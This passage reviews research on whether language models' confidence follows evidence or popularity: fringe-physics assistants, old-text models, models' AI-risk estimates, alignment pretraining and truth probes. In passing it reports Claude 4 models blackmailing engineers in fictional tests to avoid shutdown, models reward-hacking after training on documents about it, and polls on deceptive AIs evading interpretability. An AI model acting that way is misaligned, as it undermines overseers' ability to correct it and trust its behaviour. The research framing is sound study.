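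Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, built two assistants from GPT-5.1, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each assistant ten papers that opposed the mainstream view, taken from viXra, a website for fringe physics papers. Both assistants then defended fringe claims fluently. The fine-structure assistant said yes when asked whether the constant could be expressed in terms of the Madelung constant, a quantity from the study of crystals. Ordinary ChatGPT said there was no known relationship. Two physicists both scored the assistant's answer 0 out of 10 and gave ChatGPT's answer 7 and 8.

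But Collins and colleagues had told the assistants to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. The assistants complied, which shows that they defer to whoever writes the instructions. The demonstration achieved its purpose, which was to show how easily someone could build a misleading assistant. To test whether GPT-5.1 found the papers persuasive, the researchers would have had to supply them without those instructions and ask it to assess them.

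Collins and colleagues also say that models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because the mainstream dominates the internet. Their experiment does not test this popularity hypothesis. Ordinary ChatGPT could have rejected the fringe formulas because few texts endorse them, or because the formulas only fit numbers together without a physical theory.

### Models trained only on old text

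An ideal test would use a claim that most people rejected despite good evidence for it, and that later turned out to be right. Continental drift is an example. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, partly because rocks and fossils match on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s. Current models can't be used for this test because their training data includes the outcome of the dispute.

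Hiding the names does not fully solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival theories and asked which one was a reinterpretation of the other, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's aether theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with every name replaced, where chance was 50%. Accuracy on relativity stayed at 100% because a formula still identified the theory. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two invented episodes, so memory of history cannot be the whole explanation for the drop. Replacing the names apparently removed useful meaning as well.

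Telling a model to act as if its training had ended earlier doesn't work reliably either. *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum and colleagues, 2026) notes that models given this instruction still use later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The table compares three of these with a modern model on easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

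| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

The scores come from Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, who built TypewriterLM.

When a model's training text ends before a question was settled, the common view in that text can conflict with the evidence, and the text doesn't show which is right. An experimenter could ask Talkie-1930 how likely it is that continents move, then show it the matching fossils and rocks found on separate continents and ask again. Its confidence should rise if it follows the evidence, and stay close to the opinion of geologists before 1931 if it follows popularity. The experimenter would also need to test claims that were rightly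 rejected, because otherwise a model that favoured any unusual idea would pass.

Relativity and quantum theory are harder cases, because the model would have to produce the new idea as well as judge it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. GPT-1900's training text ends even earlier, but some of the puzzling observations were already in print by then, including Michelson and Morley's failure in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the aether.

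*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a model card by mhla, describes one attempt to prepare for such a test. The model was trained on general text from before 1900 and then on physics texts from the same period. Training on instructions was to follow, and then a final stage of reinforcement learning called "discovery". The card reports no results, so it provides no evidence that the model reached either theory. The final stage is also a problem for the test, because if the person or model that decides which answers earn a reward knows modern physics, the rewards can lead the old model towards the right answer without any modern text.

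Modern knowledge can also leak in through the training text. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and later editions of old books add new introductions and footnotes. According to the GPT-1900 model card, the standard base model's training text includes some material from after 1900, which is why the author made a stricter version. An early version of Talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The current version contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, although its training text is supposed to end in 1930. A single leaked page that mentions plate tectonics could spoil a test of continental drift, because a correct answer might then come from that page rather than from the evidence given in the test.

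Training the models to be assistants is another way modern material can leak in. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's replies during training, and found that an earlier version wrote in modern-style lists afterward. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training TypewriterLM only on responses whose words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of common words. They also measured how much probability models gave to descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. The models trained on old text gave lower probabilities to events after their date limits, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level. This is good evidence that the limits mostly hold, but an average over many events could miss a few leaked facts.

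Their small scale may be an even greater obstacle. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about the past, the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2, even though Talkie's training text came from the past. Poor scans are partly responsible. Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones, and that simple cleaning raises this to 70%. When they showed Talkie examples of computer code, which did not exist in 1930, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples.

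A failure by one of these models would therefore be hard to interpret. If Talkie kept rejecting continental drift after seeing the fossil evidence, it might be repeating the view of geologists of its time, or it might be unable to follow the argument. In the protein experiments, much newer models updated correctly only when they could reason at length, and none of the three old-text models has comparable ability. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than the ones that passed the protein test.

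## What models say about debated claims in AI alignment

One of the most basic contested questions in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, had 241 models from 33 developers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The models also gave a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

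The wording came from a 2023 survey, so Kauk could compare the models with 1,321 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey in detail.

| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

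Part of the difference in spread comes from the method. Kauk averaged five runs for each model, which smooths out random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. The study's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points for single model answers, still a quarter of the researchers'. The researchers also answered three years before the models did. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

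Newer models agreed more closely with each other: the standard deviation of their estimates was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for later ones. The estimates did not rise or fall significantly with release date. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. More reasoning barely changed the estimate, but maximum reasoning raised the top of the 90% interval by 2.7 points compared with medium reasoning. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

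### Why so many models answer about 10%

Kauk thinks the answers are probably not independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. The evidence is that 18% of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters". This count is crude because it would include a remark that researchers are working on safety. Each explanation also came after the answer, as in the economics study, so it may only be a justification. And a model that cites experts may be using their opinion as evidence, as a careful judge would, rather than just repeating it.

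Several other explanations would produce the same agreement, but they predict different results in further tests.

| Possible reason for the agreement | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The models weigh the same evidence well | Strong new evidence moves the estimate by about the right amount |
| They average the opinions in their training text | A different mix of opinions in the text changes the estimate |
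| They repeat one published figure | Removing that figure from the text changes the estimate |
| They prefer a round number | Other unlikely, uncertain events also get about 10% |
| They share post-training methods | Purely pretrained versions agree less |

Kauk ran none of these tests, but some of the results are relevant to them. The models were released between May 2023 and November 2026, a period in which AI changed greatly. If the models weighed evidence well, we might expect later models to give different estimates from earlier ones, though reassuring and alarming evidence could have cancelled each other out.

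Kauk's reliability figures also imply that one model's repeated answers typically varied by only about 4 points, whereas a model that reproduced the range of human opinion would answer 0% on some runs and 70% on others. The models therefore gave something closer to a central value. It is unclear which opinions that value would be the centre of, because 10% is neither the researchers' median nor their mean, and the training text contains many other estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that leaders of AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, about 3 points of it from AI.

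If the models were repeating the survey's result for this exact question, they would have answered 5%. But 10% is also prominent in the survey. It was the median answer when Grace and colleagues asked about human inability to control future AI, and their abstract highlights how many researchers gave at least a 10% chance. In a debate between models on the website of Opper, an AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro defended 10% by saying it was the consensus among the other models and close to the results of expert surveys. This is only one reply, but it shows that a model's answer can depend on other models' answers.

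Models may also tend to give round numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside AI laboratories, a 10% risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Models may have learned this usage. Kauk published the raw answers, so anyone could count how many are exactly 5%, 10% or 15%.

However, a single copied figure or a fixed habit would not easily explain why more expensive models gave higher estimates. Those models may follow the arguments better. They may also have learned more of the specialist writing on AI risk, where estimates may be higher, in which case their answers would still reflect a view's popularity. The closer agreement among newer models could come from shared post-training as well as from shared training text. Kauk tested only chat, instruction and reasoning models, with no purely pretrained versions for comparison.

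Kauk's results therefore count against the idea that the models copied the survey answer exactly, but they do not show whether the models followed opinion or evidence. In either case, the models' opinions are not independent. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, all 241 together would be about as informative as two independent judges.

### How much people disagree

The low agreement among researchers partly reflects how hard the question is, but it also depends on who answers and how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The audience at a Harvard event in 2026 gave a mean of 50.5% on a question close to Kauk's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*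 (2026) attributes much of the gap between this audience and the researchers to the audience having chosen to attend, along with changes in wording and two more years of AI progress.

Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He told Scientific American that many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Karanam reports that their answers suggest existential risk is not the main concern (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about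 misinformation.

Experts disagree about the underlying arguments as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, while the other expects advanced AI to be an agent that may escape control. The table gives each group's average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

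| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed much more on whether people can switch AI off than on whether it will want to preserve itself. But only about 10% of the people Field invited responded. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers had also done the same fellowship in Cambridge, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

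In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to instil compassion in AI systems, polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and a panel of 14 people on narrower claims. The readers cast 1,444 votes across 15 polls. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of the readers who voted agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a network's internal workings. The panel's average was close to neutral, at +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The panel averaged +1.2 and the readers −1.2 on whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) matters more than extra work on existential risks.

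These splits could help test models. A model whose confidence followed popularity among forum readers should be fairly sure that deceptive AIs can evade the tools, and one whose confidence followed the panel's views should be close to undecided. Neither group's views establish the correct answer, though. CaML acknowledges that its panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animals than alignment researchers in general are, and that the readers may have been too.

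People also understood the claims differently. One poll claim was that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models role-playing a misaligned AI. CaML explained that role-playing meant behaviour cued by the test's setup rather than stable goals, but one reader still called the question meaningless, arguing that a language model has no separate mode for being serious. Another reader said their answers to several polls could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions. Two models may likewise state different levels of confidence in such a claim because they interpreted it differently.

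### Why the alignment literature is a hard case

Alignment is a side issue for most AI researchers. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who have barely heard of an idea seldom write about it, even to reject it, so the texts that discuss instrumental convergence come mostly from people who consider it important. Its share of the corpus can therefore be much higher than its support among AI researchers.

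*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that discussions of future superintelligent AI focus heavily on the risk of misalignment. If people who are not worried have little reason to write, the frequency of a warning in the corpus is weak evidence that it is correct. But the specialists who warn about misalignment may be right, and the silence of researchers who have not studied their arguments is not evidence against those arguments.

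The specialists also influence one another. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* said the organisers had selected attendees who already shared a set of beliefs, and that widely read memos by prominent people had promoted one of the priorities in the survey. Someone who replied agreed that the group was selected but doubted that the memos had that much influence.

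Research papers in the field draw on informal writing too. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, credit essays by four writers with inspiring much of their experiment, and they based their test questions on sources such as podcasts, company blogs and *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future. OpenAI later tested the same idea using their documents and thanked one of them for comments. Such connections are normal in a small field and help researchers check one another's work. But a model that learns a claim from the essay, the paper and the follow-up has learned it from three connected sources, not three independent ones.

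Peer review does not guarantee that claims are well supported. A review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, summarised in Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), found a fragmented debate with bold claims that often lacked support. Nobody seems to have mapped the citations behind an alignment claim, as Greenberg did for a claim about beta amyloid, so nobody knows how far any particular claim has spread through repetition alone.

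The facts also change quickly. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did so, although it still misbehaved in situations unlike those it had trained on. A model whose training text ended between the two releases could be confident in a claim about "AI assistants" that was true only of the older ones. A claim about alignment therefore needs to specify a date and which models it covers before anyone can judge the evidence for it.

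### Training models on text about AI risk

Repeating a claim about AI alignment might make it true. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people may learn to predict such behaviour from an AI and then produce it, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Ordinarily, a claim's popularity doesn't affect whether it is true, as with the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

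Tice and colleagues tested it by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models. The first read ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI, hostile intelligent machines and other non-human characters. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often it chose the bad one.

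| Training text | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The amount of AI discussion clearly mattered, but it wasn't the only factor, since the same amount of extra text had a large effect in one direction and almost none in the other. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so the model trained on good behaviour learned reasons as well as examples.

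Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good behaviour. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now did better than the model trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model represents clearly.

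OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained copies of the model on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then gave them reasoning training but no safety training. The good and bad documents had the expected effects on the multiple-choice scenarios, though the differences were smaller. Copies trained on good documents and copies trained on bad ones did not differ consistently in realistic conversations or in tasks where they acted as agents.

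Anthropic had more success with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Kutasov and colleagues found that these cut the rate of blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%, and that the improvement in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning. They think Claude falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. The AI Futures Project, which studies scenarios for AI development, considers pretraining a minor influence on alignment compared with post-training. The OpenAI result supports that view for models with extensive reasoning training, but the Anthropic result suggests the right documents can still have a lasting effect.

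An earlier experiment came closer to testing the effect of claims. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in its rewards but contained no demonstrations of it. In preliminary results, the models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents.

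These researchers all measured what models did, and none reports asking the models how probable a claim about AI was. A model could choose a deceptive action in a story because deception is common in the genre, while giving a low probability to real AI systems being deceptive. Tice and colleagues have published their models, so someone could ask all four Kauk's question. Models this small may answer erratically, but the token probabilities they give to different figures would show whether training on more text about AI risk makes a higher estimate more likely.

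### Research assistants that rate alignment hypotheses

AI systems can already do some alignment research well. In an Anthropic experiment, AI systems devised methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, and the best of these outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The experiment scored every method on benchmarks, so a popular but useless idea would have failed no matter how confident the system was in it.

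An assistant that rates hypotheses gets no such correction. If its ratings follow popularity, it will underrate good ideas that are too new to have many advocates. Consulting several assistants would not help much, because models tend to agree with one another more than experts do, as they did on the economics propositions.

Publishing the ratings can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. Kauk's title states the 10% figure, and future models will probably read it. If those models repeat the figure and other authors report the models' answers, it will seem increasingly well supported even though nobody has added evidence about AI. This is less likely if the ratings are published with the evidence behind them.

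For now, an assistant's rating of an alignment hypothesis is better treated as a rough summary of opinion than as a probability. The assistant may be more useful for finding evidence against a popular claim or working out what two rival hypotheses predict, because a person can check the results. No one has yet measured how closely its ratings follow popularity. Ceron and colleagues counted positions on policy issues in training text, but nobody appears to have done the same for alignment claims.

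## Tests that separate agreement in the training text from support by evidence

To find out how closely a model's confidence follows popularity, researchers need claims whose popularity doesn't match the evidence. A crossed design includes such claims by varying popularity in the training text and support from evidence independently. Half of the popular claims have strong evidence for them and half have strong evidence against them, and the same is true of the unpopular claims.

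Popular claims with poor support are fairly easy to find. For example, 97% of citations favoured the claim that beta amyloid injures muscle fibres, although most of the papers with relevant data did not. Unpopular claims with strong support are rarer, because writers begin to repeat a claim once they recognise the evidence for it. Researchers can invent such claims and write the training text themselves, or they can use models trained on old text, for which continental drift would be an unpopular claim with strong support.

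### Measuring the two influences

For each claim, the researcher needs the model's stated confidence *p*, the corpus share *s* and the likelihood ratio *L* of the evidence. A regression then estimates how much weight the model gives to each:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *c* log *L*.

The equation uses log-odds because, under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds log *L* to the log-odds of a claim. A model that updates correctly therefore has *c* = 1. The weight on popularity is *b*, and *a* measures how sure the model sounds in general. If the model's stated confidence is only a habit of wording, *b* and *c* are both near zero and the model gives much the same figure for every claim.

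Here is an example with invented figures for a model's average confidence in four groups of claims.

| | Evidence favours the claim (*L* = 10) | Evidence opposes the claim (*L* = 1/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of texts agree with it | 95% | 80% |
| 20% of texts agree with it | 65% | 30% |

In natural log-odds, the top row is 2.94 and 1.39, and the bottom row is 0.62 and −0.85. The rows differ by 2.28 on average, and the log-odds of the corpus share differ by 2.77, so *b* = 2.28/2.77 = 0.82. The columns differ by 1.51 on average, and log *L* differs by 4.61, so *c* = 1.51/4.61 = 0.33. The average of all four log-odds gives *a* = 1.03.

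This imaginary model's confidence depends far too little on evidence. The evidence is 100 times more favourable in the left column than in the right, so the odds should be 100 times higher, but the model's are only 4.5 times higher. Its odds are almost 10 times higher in the top row than in the bottom row. Its confidence is also too high in general, since *a* = 1.03 means 74% confidence in a claim on which the texts are evenly split and there is no evidence either way.

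The crossing matters because nobody can measure evidence perfectly. Suppose a model's confidence depends only on the true strength of the evidence, but half of the variation in the researchers' estimates of log *L* is random error. In a crossed design, *c* falls from 1 to 0.5 and *b* correctly stays at zero. Now suppose corpus share and true support are scaled to vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, as they might in claims picked from ordinary debates. The regression would then give *b* = 0.59 and *c* = 0.26, so the model would appear to follow popularity even though it ignores it.

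### The right weight on popularity

A perfect reasoner could still have a nonzero *b*, because the researcher's *L* covers only the evidence the researcher listed, and the people who wrote the training text may have known of more. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models agreement among several LLMs and explains when it is informative. If the LLMs' wrong answers differ from one another, the most common answer is usually right. If the LLMs share errors, a wrong answer can be the majority answer, and when they all give the same wrong answer, no measure of agreement can detect it.

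The correct value of *b* therefore depends on the effective number of independent sources. Suppose 80% of the texts agree with a claim, and together they provide as much evidence as three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time. Agreeing sources then outnumber disagreeing ones by 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8, which multiplies the odds by (0.6/0.4)^1.8, or about 2.1. The log of that is 0.73, and dividing it by 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% share, gives a correct *b* of 0.53. With ten independent sources, it would be 1.75. The weight of 0.82 in the invented example could be too high or too low, depending on how much the writers copied one another.

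Researchers could also estimate the correct weights from claims with known answers by fitting a similar regression that predicts whether each claim is true instead of the model's confidence in it. The weights would show how much popularity and evidence each help to predict the truth. A model whose *b* is much higher than the *b* in this regression relies too heavily on popularity, at least for claims of that kind. This benchmark would be only approximate for contested claims, since they may differ from settled ones.

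### How expert ratings can bring consensus back in

If researchers estimated *L* by asking experts how strong the evidence is, the ratings would partly measure expert consensus, because experts know what their colleagues believe. A geologist in 1930 who was sure that continents do not move might have called the matching fossils weak evidence for that reason. A model that followed the consensus would then get a high *c*, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it followed the evidence.

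Several precautions reduce the problem. Instead of asking raters for a general rating of strength, researchers can ask how probable the result is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. They can collect these estimates before raters know how the experiment came out, and replace the names of the rival theories with neutral labels. They can also recruit supporters of both sides. If supporters of a claim put the likelihood ratio at 4 and opponents put it at 1.5, the researchers should run the regression with each figure and check whether the conclusion holds. Invented problems, such as the protein worlds with published rules, need no raters because the likelihoods are known exactly.

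### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Another approach compares people's answers with their predictions of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expected others to vote. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outvoted. The "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted, which here was the correct answer, no.

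Prelec and colleagues explain why this works with an idealised version of the question. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people would say yes. If it were not, 2 out of 3 still would. The voters know these rates, and everyone starts with odds of 7 to 5 that it is the capital. Each voter has one private clue, which determines their vote. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter is 2/3 confident in yes and predicts that the share of yes votes will be

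2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86%.

A no voter is 5/6 confident in no and predicts that 5/7 of people, or 71%, will vote yes. The average prediction is 81% yes, but only 67% vote yes, so no gets 33% of the vote instead of the predicted 19%.

They constructed a similar version of a question whose popular answer is right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
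|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence figures but opposite correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Likewise, even if we knew what share of authors in a training corpus held each view and how sure they all were, we could not always tell which view their evidence supported.

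Across 490 questions put to people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. When art professionals valued a $100,000 work, each had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The method compensated for this dependence between opinions by accepting a high valuation with only about 25% of the votes.

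Prelec and colleagues point out that even with ideal voters, the surprisingly popular method can select a wrong answer, because the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. Their proof also assumes a very large number of voters who reason perfectly. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) relaxes these assumptions by treating the task as statistical inference from imperfect answers, and its model can use several questions to estimate who has expertise. A published poll can also make the method fail. If every respondent repeats the poll's figures as a prediction, the predictions match the votes and no answer is surprisingly popular. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses a related scoring rule to train models, notes that public information about opinions weakens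 that rule too.

### Attempts with language models

The method has worked poorly with language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried it on five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. In separate prompts, the models answered yes-or-no or true-or-false questions, stated their confidence and predicted what percentage of language models would give each answer. Each model answered every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. Neither this method nor any of the others they tested consistently beat majority voting across four sets of questions.

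On 35 expert-level questions, the answer that was less popular than predicted was right 80% of the time, so the method usually chose the wrong answer. This is weak evidence against the method, because the models' accuracy on these questions was as low as 5.7%, and almost any rule that reversed their answers would have done well. An appendix reports that the method produced large gains on these questions, which contradicts the main results.

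The models predicted one another's votes well, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and nearly as closely related to the agreement they expected. This result bears more directly on the popularity hypothesis, though agreement among models may differ from how common a view is in the training text. Some of the agreement has nothing to do with views in that text. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed more than chance would explain.

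The surprisingly popular method needs a minority of respondents who know the answer and expect to be outvoted. A group of models trained on similar text may not include such a minority, and asking the same model repeatedly won't create one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a median correlation of 1.00 between the judgements of repeated samples from one model.

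*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof that suggests the surprisingly popular rule should do worse than majority voting when combining language models' answers. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. An inverse rule, which uses the predictions that would go with the opposite answers, was right 90.5% of the time.

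But the proof does not cover the Philadelphia problem, because it assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is known, which rules out a shared misconception. Ai and colleagues also calculated the models' predictions from how often pairs of models agreed over the whole set of questions, rather than asking the models for them, so the predictions could not show that a particular question tends to fool people. Shared errors were still hard to correct in practice. On questions from the MMLU benchmark where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7% and their best method 24.8%.

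The idea is more promising for polls of human experts. A survey could ask physicists which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favour and how they expect their colleagues to answer. Researchers could combine the two answers into a measure of informed opinion, then compare a model's confidence with both that measure and the plain vote.

### Asking a model for two figures

A simpler step is to ask a model for the probability that a claim is true and, separately, for the percentage of experts who would agree with it. Researchers can check the percentage against a poll even when nobody can check the probability. For example, they could compare a model's estimate of support for the Copenhagen interpretation with the 36% found among physicists surveyed in 2025.

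If the model's credence and its forecast of expert opinion are nearly the same for every claim, the model may be using expert opinion as its answer. If they differ, the next step is to check whether the differences follow the evidence, with credence below the forecast for popular claims with weak support and above it for unpopular claims with strong support. A difference alone proves little, because a model could appear independent by subtracting ten points from every forecast.

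Models put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, twice the median in the survey of AI researchers. Asking a model to forecast that median and to give its own estimate would help to explain the difference. If it forecasts the median correctly but still gives 10% as its own estimate, it is not simply repeating what it takes to be the researchers' view. The two questions should be in separate conversations, because a model can adjust its second answer to fit its first.

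### Looking for truth inside the network

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information that its network contains. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models to separate true statements from false ones, then tested whether the probes were only detecting likely text.

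One study used negation to separate how probable a statement is from whether it is true. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the largest model gave the text, but for negated statements the correlation was −0.63. On sets where truth and probability conflicted, a probe trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance, while truth probes trained on other subjects did much better. In the larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Adding a probe's direction to the network's activity could also make a model treat a false statement as true, so that direction affects the model's answers.

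Marks and Tegmark's test separates a statement's truth from the probability of its tokens, but not from the share of training texts that agree with it. A model may assign a high probability to the words "The city of Paris is not in France", but nearly every text that takes a position says that Paris is in France. All the statements in the test were uncontroversial, so the true view was always the popular one, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell truth from "commonly believed".

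Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to find what a model knows without using any labelled answers. It could therefore be applied to contested questions. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability. Training minimises the sum, over all questions, of

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

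The first term is small when the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, as they should. The second is small when the probe gives one of them a much higher probability than the other. The researchers hoped that few things in a network other than its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can perfectly satisfy both terms of the contrast-consistent search loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, both terms would be zero for a probe that gave "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentioned a cat, and did the reverse for all other questions.

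They also showed that this happens in practice. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and added at random "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative". In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert whom everyone agreed with and copied. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, they told the model only that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the probes still predicted her answers on that subject.

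Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps them predict text. The beliefs of most authors would be just as useful and would satisfy the same formula. A probe could therefore detect popular opinion, and researchers could mistake it for the model's knowledge. They add that their own probe may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks" matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than any opinion.

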